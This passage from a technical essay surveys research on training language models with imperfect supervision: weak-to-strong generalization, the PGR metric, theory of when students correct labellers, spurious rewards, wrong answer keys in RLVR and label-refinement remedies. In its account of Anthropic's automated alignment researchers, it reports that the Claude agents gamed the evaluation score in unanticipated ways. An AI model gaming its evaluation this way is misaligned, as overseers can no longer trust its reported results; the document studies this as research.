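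An invented example shows why it helps to split agreement by whether the supervisor was right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the ceiling model on 90%. The student agrees with 92% of the supervisor's right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, disagreeing with a wrong one means being right, so the student's accuracy is

0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.644 + 0.165 ≈ 0.81

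and PGR is (0.809 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) ≈ 0.55. Now suppose the student copies 90% of the errors and treats the right answers as before. Its accuracy falls to 0.644 + 0.030 ≈ 0.67 and PGR to about −0.13, so it is worse than its supervisor. The break-even point is at about 81% of the errors. Above that, the right answers the student spoils outnumber the wrong ones it corrects.

Overall agreement is about 78% in the first case and 91% in the second. But a student that agreed with 78% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones would also agree with 78% overall, and its accuracy would be only 61%.

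When Burns and colleagues made this split, they found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, and that agreement fell most steeply where the supervisor was wrong. This surprised them, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones. But on a yes/no question, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the trend may simply be due to larger models having more knowledge.

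For the same reason, some agreement with errors involves no copying. The ceiling model in the example gets 10% of questions wrong. If the supervisor gets all of those wrong too, the ceiling model agrees with a third of the supervisor's errors even though it never saw any weak labels. The baseline for the student's 45% is therefore 33%, not zero.

The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor had labeled wrong. In a few settings, as in the first case above, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it was trained on.

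The student also copied more of its supervisor's errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on the text tasks by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Finding that moment requires true labels, and stopping according to the weak labels lost about 10 of those points. Zhu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, trained on labels from keyword rules, also learned the task before it learned the labeller's mistakes.

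A student that copies errors may still have learned something about the task. Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the largest model's internal activations, using true labels. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, even where its outputs repeated the mistakes.

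### How easily a student can copy

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for future models. Models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the outputs of small language models. A more capable student might therefore imitate a human supervisor more easily than these students could imitate their weak supervisors.

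They tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's answer to every question as someone's opinion and asking what the student thought. The student could fit the labels perfectly by repeating the opinion, and it mostly did. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

Less artificial tests gave similar results. As in Dong and colleagues' seed-word experiments, the number of wrong labels stayed fixed while the examples that had them changed. The student often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were placed at random, but it began fitting the errors much sooner when they were on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn. In another test, both models were linear classifiers, and the supervisor used only some of the student's features. The student could therefore reproduce anything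 the supervisor did, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. It improved a lot when the labels had the same number of errors placed at random.

A labeller's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a student model will learn from its labels. A fixed rule that is right 80% of the time may be a worse teacher than a small model that is right 75% of the time, if the rule's mistakes are easier to learn.

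They also warn that GPT-4's pretraining data probably included questions much like the test questions, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. An experiment with images partly addresses this concern. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label photographs for newer vision models that had never seen a class label in pretraining. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the photographs, and the larger of the two students was right on 64.2%. That student's ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was about 42%.

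### When theory predicts correction

A student trained on partly wrong labels can outperform its labeller in two ways, which Hunter Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan distinguished in a 2024 analysis. In pseudolabel correction, the student is right on examples that the labeller got wrong. In coverage expansion, it is right on examples that the labeller left unlabelled, as labelling functions do when they abstain. Both depend on the labels of similar examples. If most of the examples that resemble a mislabelled one have correct labels, a student that treats similar inputs alike cannot reproduce the mistake without getting the others wrong too. But if the mislabelled examples all resemble each other, like posts about cars that mention "windows", the easiest way to fit their labels is to copy the mistake.

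Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that ordinary training can produce such corrections in a small artificial problem. The problem is like classifying photographs of cats and dogs when faces are easy to recognise and tails are hard. The supervisor is a linear model that can only use faces, so it is right half the time on photographs that show only a tail. Many photographs show both, and the supervisor labels those correctly because of the face. The student, a two-layer network, learns from them what each kind of tail looks like. It can then classify photographs that show only a tail, including ones the supervisor got wrong. This works only if enough photographs show both features and training stops in time. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fitted every weak label, its error on new photographs rose to nearly the supervisor's level.

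For numerical predictions, the size of the gain has a simple formula, which Charikar and colleagues derived in 2024. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate it for a student that fits its labels as closely as it can by least squares. One can split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. The student reproduces the first part in full and drops the second. If the student is also able to represent the truth, then

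supervisor's error = student's error + misfit

where all three are mean squares, and the misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Suppose a supervisor's error is 5, of which the student can represent 4. The student's error will be 4 and its misfit 1. The student improves on its supervisor by exactly the amount by which it fails to fit the labels.

A second supervisor might have an error of 6, of which the student can represent only 1. This supervisor is less accurate, but a student trained on its labels ends up with an error of 1 instead of 4. Li and Cai prove that choosing or weighting supervisors by their own errors can leave the student with arbitrarily many times the lowest error it could reach. Label models like those Ratner and colleagues use weight their sources by estimated accuracy, so they can favor the wrong source even when the estimates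 are perfect.

Unlabelled data alone cannot show whether training a student on a supervisor's labels helps or harms. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and resulting students, where only the truth differs. In one, a supervisor's error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25, so training on the labels does harm. In the other, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so it helps. Telling the two situations apart requires clean labels. The number needed depends on how the candidate students differ from each other, not on the size of the student, so it can be small. The theory covers only students that respond linearly to their labels, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen network, and does not cover fine-tuning a whole language model.

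Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They model a pretrained language model as a mixture of ways of answering, and the desired behaviour as the same ways in different proportions. The student has to learn those proportions from biased weak labels. Under these assumptions, plain training on weak labels never reaches the desired behaviour, however much data there is, because it blends two biased sources.

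Somerstep and colleagues then consider label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes new labels for the student to train on. The examples help the strong model infer which way of answering is wanted, but unless they rule out every other way, some of the new labels will follow a wrong one. If the model infers the right way with 90% probability, about a tenth of the refined labels will follow other ways, and refining labels for more questions does not reduce that share. They also describe a procedure that converges on the desired behaviour, but call it idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematics. In their test on the GSM8K school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' solutions. It did better with refined labels, but not as well as with solutions from a capable model.

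The pessimistic result is consistent with the others because it assumes that the student can represent the errors in the labels. But it means that a positive PGR on one task is little reason to expect a positive PGR on another.

### Unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Real labellers often have to label less familiar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet on clean photographs, then had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of these corruptions, the student ended up less accurate than AlexNet.

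They then tried three collections with natural shifts and developed a method called RAVEN that uses several supervisors. RAVEN first trains the student only on images where all the supervisors agree. It then alternates between training the student on a weighted average of their labels and adjusting the weights to fit the student's predictions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ordinary ImageNet photographs for comparison.

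| Images | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, RAVEN with three | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Without access to true labels, RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor. But it recovered only 16% of the gap on average across the three shifted collections, compared with 2% for a single supervisor. Its supervisors differed only in their random starting points, so they probably shared many mistakes. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all three supervisors make, and starting training with the labels they agree on can reinforce it.

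For reward models, weak labels may be a smaller part of the problem. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on preference labels from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then tested them on other preference datasets that covered the same quality (helpfulness or harmlessness). Gains on the training dataset often did not carry over. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.5 on another. On unfamiliar datasets, plainly trained students averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. The rest remained when the student trained on true preferences, so most of the shortfall comes from moving between datasets.

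Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises large differences between the student's internal activations and those of the pretrained model. It reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.2 points. But a Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on another dataset, so staying close to the pretrained model does not always help.

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. On one dataset in these experiments, the two differed by only about a quarter of a point, so a student that gained 0.45 points had a PGR of 173%.

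In 2026, Anthropic used PGR as a target for automated research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of its researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, or about 800 hours summed across the copies, and reached 0.97 on a chat dataset at a cost of about $18,000.

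The PGR of 0.97 is impressive, but a result on one dataset is weak evidence that training on weak labels is a solved problem. Computing PGR requires true labels, and the agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, so the scores gave them information about those labels. Burns and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because they also checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods. To guard against it, they held out their largest model and about half of the text datasets. In a technical account of the project, Anthropic reports that the agents also gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and names evaluation design as the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains did not hold up in production.

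### Preference training on unreliable labels

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers, then train it further on comparisons between its own answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used unreliable supervision in both stages. A small model wrote the example answers, and a classifier built from the same small model judged which of two answers was better. The models trained on this supervision had 7 or 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

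In the first stage, the students beat their supervisors in all four settings but stayed well below the ceiling, much as Burns and colleagues had found. The second stage added little or nothing, and sometimes made the student worse. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. A parameter called β controls how strongly DPO penalises moving away from the starting model.

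Ye and colleagues traced the failure to a trade-off in setting β. With a low β, the student can change enough to unlearn the mistakes from the first stage, but it also learns to exploit the judge's errors. A high β prevents this exploitation but also prevents most of the useful change. When they replaced the judge with one that always picked the better answer, a low β worked best and DPO helped, even after a first stage of training on unreliable answers. DPO had therefore failed because the comparisons were unreliable.

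They got better results from the same judge by using it to repair the training data. Their method splits the example answers into two halves, trains a model on each half, and has each model answer the questions in the other half. The judge compares each new answer with the existing one. The method replaces at most 15% of the answers per round, choosing the replacements the judge is most confident about, and then trains a new student from the original pretrained model. This beat DPO in all four settings. Replacing the same share of answers without consulting the judge made the results worse, so the judge's comparisons were useful despite its errors.

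A smaller study with people gave a similar result. Workers had one or two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described woodland missing from maps, and another later replaced that answer with the model's correct explanation. This time DPO improved the student, and the researchers think this is because comparing these answers was easy enough for people even in a hurry. DPO's gains then levelled off, while repairing the data kept helping.

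Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and not the methods that train a separate reward model and then optimise against it.

### From labels to rewards

The experiments on weak labels do not transfer directly to RLVR. The most important difference is that inactive wrong labels affect the model in supervised training but not in RLVR. When a weaker model writes the key, the active ones are mostly the mistakes that both models tend to make. (The experiments with weaker models writing mathematics keys come up in the next section.)

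The confidence loss does not carry over easily either. Its rounding step assumes a few possible answers in known proportions, which a mathematics problem does not have. The weak labels in the text experiments were also probabilities, so labels the supervisor was unsure of had less influence on the student. An answer key usually lists a single answer without the labeller's confidence, so the checker gives the same reward for matching it however sure the labeller was.

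Correction may also be less stable under reinforcement learning. In the theory, a student improves because it fails to fit some of its labels. In RLVR, each such failure on an active wrong label costs the policy reward, so a policy that starts out right can lose its advantage over the labeller as training continues. Burns and colleagues did not run the reinforcement learning step, and they list the effect of optimising against a weakly trained reward model as an open question. Their PGRs for reward modelling describe accuracy on a fixed set of replies. A policy trained against such a reward model would produce new replies, and would tend towards those that the reward model overrates. (The experiments with a weaker model as judge test this directly.)

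Agreement on the labeller's errors is still a useful measure in RLVR, but it needs a different baseline, because a policy already gives some of the key's wrong answers before training. An experimenter can count how often the policy's rollouts match the wrong entries before and after training. If the matches become more frequent, training has taught the policy the labeller's mistakes. If they become rarer while the policy improves on the questions the key has right, the policy has learned the task despite those mistakes. Both counts require knowing which entries are wrong, at least for a sample.

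## Wrong answers in a mathematics key: random errors and a model's own mistakes

The best evidence on how wrong answer keys affect RLVR comes from a dispute about mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model's test scores rose almost as much with worthless rewards as with correct ones. If that held generally, developers could stop worrying about errors in their answer keys. Later experiments with a cleaner set of wrong answers found that they do harm, and also help to explain the original result.

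### Gains from worthless rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. They used questions from the public DeepScaleR collection and varied only the reward rule. The table shows how much the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from its initial 49.4% after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
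| Matching the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Matching the correct answer, with a single training question | 26.0 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

To build a key of wrong answers, the researchers labeled each training question with the model's most common answer and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. In principle, every label was therefore wrong and active, and the policy gave it more often than any other answer.

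The gains were much smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, coin flips and wrong labels each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The effects also depended on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. Wrong labels also helped the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but the two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct labels. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the worthless rewards.

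### Three explanations

The success of the coin-flip rewards is the hardest result to explain. It can't be because most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, since most of the unrewarded answers would then have been right too. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which makes the average advantage zero, so it pushes the unrewarded answers down as much as it pushes the rewarded ones up.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. GRPO often updates the policy several times on the same batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far these updates move it. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the rollout was generated. If the ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores updates that would push it further out but still allows updates that bring it back.

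Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9. The upper limit is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks a push upwards. The lower limit is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and clipping blocks downward pushes below it. Coin-flip rewards push both ways equally often, but clipping can block only the downward pushes, so the token's probability drifts up. A token with a probability of 0.05 has limits of 0.04 and 0.06 and can easily cross either, so it doesn't get the same upward drift. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, even when the rewards carry no information.

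For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code and made up the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, but only 28.0% of the others. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share with Python to 95.6%. To test whether the habit itself mattered, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers turned clipping off, coin-flip rewards no longer gave reliable gains, and some runs improved while others got worse by chance.

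Python use explains only part of the improvement. When answers containing Python earned no reward, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but wrong labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism open, but the version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 gives clipping as the main explanation.

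A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions, which is called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested rewards based on coin flips, rewards based on wrong majority answers, and inverted rewards, which are given for every wrong answer but no right one. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen.

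*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes the contamination it tries to explain.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both accounts. It argues that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything, and that clipping under random rewards mainly affects entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. It also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the model. As a sensible precaution, it took its training questions from sources that do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's published list, but the charge of contamination mainly concerns the test questions.

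Gupta and Joshi consider the matter open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also partly compatible, since clipping could strengthen a model's existing habits and contamination could make those habits unusually successful on old benchmarks. The difference between results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME is good evidence that contamination matters, because the two contests have the same format and similar difficulty. The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy before training varied a lot with the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it. A different prompt could therefore have produced much of the 21-point gain without any training. None of the three explanations requires the model to have learned any mathematics from the coin flips.

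### What J predicts for random errors

A coin flip gives right and wrong answers the same average reward, so J = 0. Rad and colleagues worked out what should happen at other values. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest case, with one right way and one wrong way to answer,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts. The size of a positive J affects only the speed. With J = 0.5, by their estimate, training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker, but it ends in the same place.

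That last prediction assumes that training can keep changing the policy. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. In the theory, the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J means a worse final policy.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B. They treated the unit test results as correct, then randomly flipped the rewards of individual rollouts. They trained for two passes over 10,239 problems and measured accuracy on 594 others. Each figure is an average of five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% on the first attempt.

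| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect, with a collapse even at −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether training with a low positive J would eventually catch up.

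False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, and the equation can account for this. At the start, *p* is about 0.87. If the checker rejects 70% of right programs and accepts no wrong ones, rewards are rare and σ is about 0.19. If it accepts every right program and 70% of wrong ones, σ is about 0.44. J/σ is therefore about 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the policy should initially learn more than twice as fast when the errors are false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead cite a result about the last stage of training, but that result favours the checker without false negatives, and that checker did worse here.

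Lv and colleagues had reported even greater tolerance in 2025, in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. They flipped every reward on some of the questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. With 40% of questions flipped, J averages 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing.

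However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when only 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was 0.4. Another study in the survey found that flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A third, which used a KL penalty and no clipping, found drops of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. J predicts the direction of training fairly well for Qwen models trained with random errors, but it does not predict how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

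Flipping a question's reward also differs from giving it a wrong key entry. Every wrong answer is then rewarded, so the reward doesn't favor one particular mistake the way a wrong key entry does.

### Removing the right answers from a wrong key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the key of wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used. They checked 20 entries by hand and found that eight were actually right. Some questions had several right answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer because it was written in a different form.

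They then cleaned the whole key. GPT-5 Pro received each question with its original reference answer and listed every right answer it could find. A rule-based checker, math-verify, compared the supposedly wrong label with that list. If it found no match, GPT-5 judged whether the label was equivalent to any answer on the list. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand, added the mistakes they found to GPT-5's instructions, ran GPT-5 again and checked a new sample.

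The pipeline only has to find the right answers among the wrong ones, so some mistakes do little harm. If GPT-5 Pro lists a wrong answer as right, the researchers lose a usable question, but the remaining key is still wrong. Missing a right label is more serious because it leaves a correct answer in a key that is supposed to be wrong.

The last sample of 100 contained no errors. If the judge's error rate were *e*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, though it may not be zero.

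The cleaning removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 questions. That percentage seems low given the first check, because if 16.4% of the labels had been right, a random sample of 20 would have contained eight or more right ones only about once in a hundred tries. The first sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the pipeline may have missed some right labels, which is a reason to treat 16.4% as a minimum.

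### The effect of training on the cleaned key

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and three passes through the data. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the wrong labels than when trained on correct ones, 10.0 points lower on the AIME and 8.5 points lower on the AMC, an easier American competition. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the gap on MATH-500 was only 5.0 points. Removing the right answers probably explains much of the difference, but the two teams also used different training software.

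A control run rewarded any answer in a box, whatever its value. It did as well as training on the wrong labels or better, by 1.2 to 5.6 points. Matching a wrong label requires a readable final answer in the right place, so the policy could still learn to format its answers from the wrong key, as it could from the box reward. Shao and colleagues had suggested this explanation. They also suggested that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the rewarded reasoning is mostly sound, but the control run provides no evidence that this helped.

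It also explains why accuracy did not collapse. On a question with one right answer, an active wrong label makes J negative, so the theory predicts that the wrong answer will take over. That may well have happened on the training questions, but a habit such as boxing the answer carries over to test questions, where it helps the policy get credit on questions it could already solve. J describes only which answers training favours on a single question, so it leaves out the effect of that training on other questions.

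The training reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. This is unsurprising, because Shao and colleagues had selected the wrong labels from the answers the model gave most often. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the worse key was much better.

Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, is one of three other measurements that show how the policy changed. The policy trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model only at *k* = 1. With more attempts it fell up to 6.1 points behind, so the untrained model could sometimes solve problems that the trained one could not. Training on correct labels gave a higher pass@k than any alternative.

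Responses were also shorter after training on wrong labels, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct ones. Accuracy and pass@k were lower as well, although shorter answers are not necessarily worse. The policy's entropy was 9% lower on average during training, so it settled sooner on the answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the policy is rewarded for those answers, so it explores less and becomes less likely to find the right one.

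Averaged over the benchmarks, the harm grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With an entirely wrong key, accuracy peaked after about 200 of the 600 training steps and then declined. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they trained student models on weak labels. In both cases, a developer would need correct answers to know when to stop training.

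Zhu and Kang also tried labels that were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, and the researchers stopped after two passes because the policy was collapsing. The drop is surprising because one would expect most of these labels to be inactive and only waste computing time.

They do not explain this, but small whole numbers are common answers to competition problems, so the policy must sometimes have matched a random label by chance. GRPO gives rare matches a large advantage, about +3.9 for a single match among 16 rollouts, so these matches may have supplied nearly all of the training signal. If so, a label that the policy very rarely matches can do more harm than the rarity of those matches suggests, at least when no correct labels outweigh it.

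Unlike these random labels, Shao and colleagues' coin flips ignore the answer altogether. So the collapse does not contradict the gains from coin flips, and the cleaning of the key is irrelevant to those gains.

### Why the policy learns its own mistakes so easily

GRPO pulls the policy most strongly towards answers that it already gives about half the time. In a large group, the pull towards an answer with probability *p* has strength √(p(1 − p)). That is about 0.49 for a wrong answer that the policy gives 40% of the time and about 0.22 for a right one that it gives 5% of the time. GRPO therefore reinforces wrong labels especially strongly when they are the policy's own most common mistakes.

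The mistakes also come from habits the policy already has, such as not checking a special case. One habit can produce answers that match many wrong labels, and each reward strengthens it. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments did better than their supervisors by failing to reproduce some of their errors, but a policy easily reproduces errors it already makes.

Several methods try to correct rewards for errors at a known rate. The simplest, called a backward correction, replaces each reward with

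corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the false-negative rate is 0.2, so J is 0.7. A reward of 1 becomes about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. Right answers then earn 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 on average, and wrong answers earn 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0, as they would with a perfect checker. However, dividing by a small J magnifies chance variation. A forward correction avoids that problem and needs only the false-negative rate.

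These corrections can work when their assumptions roughly hold. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a checker that rejected right answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on a key in which half of the labels were the model's own mistakes. They gave the correction the true error rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate, and it still did no better than plain GRPO. The apple question from the introduction, where the key has 12 instead of 15, shows why. A correction with a single error rate for the whole dataset changes every 1 in the same way and every 0 in the same way, so training still favors 12 over 15. Fixing this would require an error rate for each question, but someone who knew which questions had wrong labels could remove them.

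They also tried four variants of GRPO, named Dr. GRPO, TIS, DAPO and SAPO, which change how the algorithm normalises, filters or clips its updates. With half of the labels wrong, none of the five methods improved on plain GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct labels. DAPO and TIS also drop groups with uniform rewards, but that does not help here, because the policy's own mistakes are active almost by definition. (The team found a loss of similar size in text-to-SQL, where people had made the errors, and the section on auditing covers that experiment.)

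### Separating active from inactive labels

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of wrong label. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the labels. The inactive errors were strings that the model was unlikely to produce. For active errors, they waited until the model gave a wrong answer during training and used that answer as the label, which kept the labels active as the model changed.

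The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8. OLR is the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
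| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active errors did more harm at every level, but with 30% to 70% of labels wrong the difference was less than two points. It was larger on three tests outside competition mathematics, where accuracy with half the labels wrong averaged 57.2% for inactive errors and 49.1% for active ones. The difference was clearest at 90%, where the 80 remaining correct labels still raised accuracy by more than 11 points with inactive errors, but the policy ended up worse than before training with active ones. Some of the figures vary irregularly, as expected with only 800 questions, so the small differences mean little.

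Early in training, the policy improved at a similar rate on questions with correct labels and questions with wrong ones. With half of the labels wrong and active, its most common answer was soon right on over 60% of each group. Accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind only later. Yang and colleagues explain the early improvement on mislabelled questions by noting that all questions share the same network, so an update that teaches correct reasoning on one question also helps on others.

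Their theory says that this help outweighs the wrong labels if the share of wrong labels is below

γG꜀ / (γG꜀ + Gₙ)

Here γ measures how much an update towards the right answer on a correctly labelled question also favours the right answer on a mislabelled one. G꜀ and Gₙ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions. If G꜀ and Gₙ are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third, and above it the policy learns the wrong labels. The theory also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. That assumption fails for the key that Zhu and Kang cleaned, where the wrong label was the policy's most common answer.

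### Replacing labels during training

The remedy, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses this early improvement to correct the key. The policy first trains on the original labels for several passes, with five working best in most settings. On each pass, the algorithm records the most common answer to each question and its pass rate, the share of rollouts that gave it. It then replaces the label with the current most common answer if the pass rate is rising fast enough and that answer has been the most common on more passes than any other.

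Suppose the policy answers the apple question eight times on each of five passes, and 15 is always its most common answer, appearing 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 times. The line that best fits 15's share of the answers rises by 0.075 per pass. This is above 0.05, the threshold that generally worked best, so 15 replaces the wrong label, 12.

When half of the labels were active errors, more than 90% of the answers that OLR selected were right, rising towards 100% during training. Dropping either condition lowered this accuracy by about 20 points. Across all settings, OLR raised the mathematics average by 3.6 points with inactive errors and 3.9 with active ones. With 4,000 training problems and 50% wrong labels, the gains were 5.6 and 3.6 points, respectively.

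A standard remedy from supervised training did much worse. It keeps the examples with the smallest training loss, on the theory that a model fits correct labels first. With active errors, it lowered the average from 35.5% to 18.1%, well below the untrained model's. In RLVR, a small loss often means that every rollout earned the same reward, so the method keeps the questions from which the policy learns least.

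Both of OLR's conditions measure the policy's confidence, so OLR can fail when the policy grows steadily more confident in a mistake. If the key has 12 for the apple question and the policy also settles on 12, OLR leaves the wrong label in place. If the key has 15 and the policy increasingly answers 12, OLR replaces a right label with a wrong one. When 90% of the labels were wrong and active, OLR only brought the policy back to about where it had started. OLR repairs a key when the policy's reasoning is better than the labels, but it helps little with mistakes that the policy shares with its labeller.

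### A weaker model as labeller

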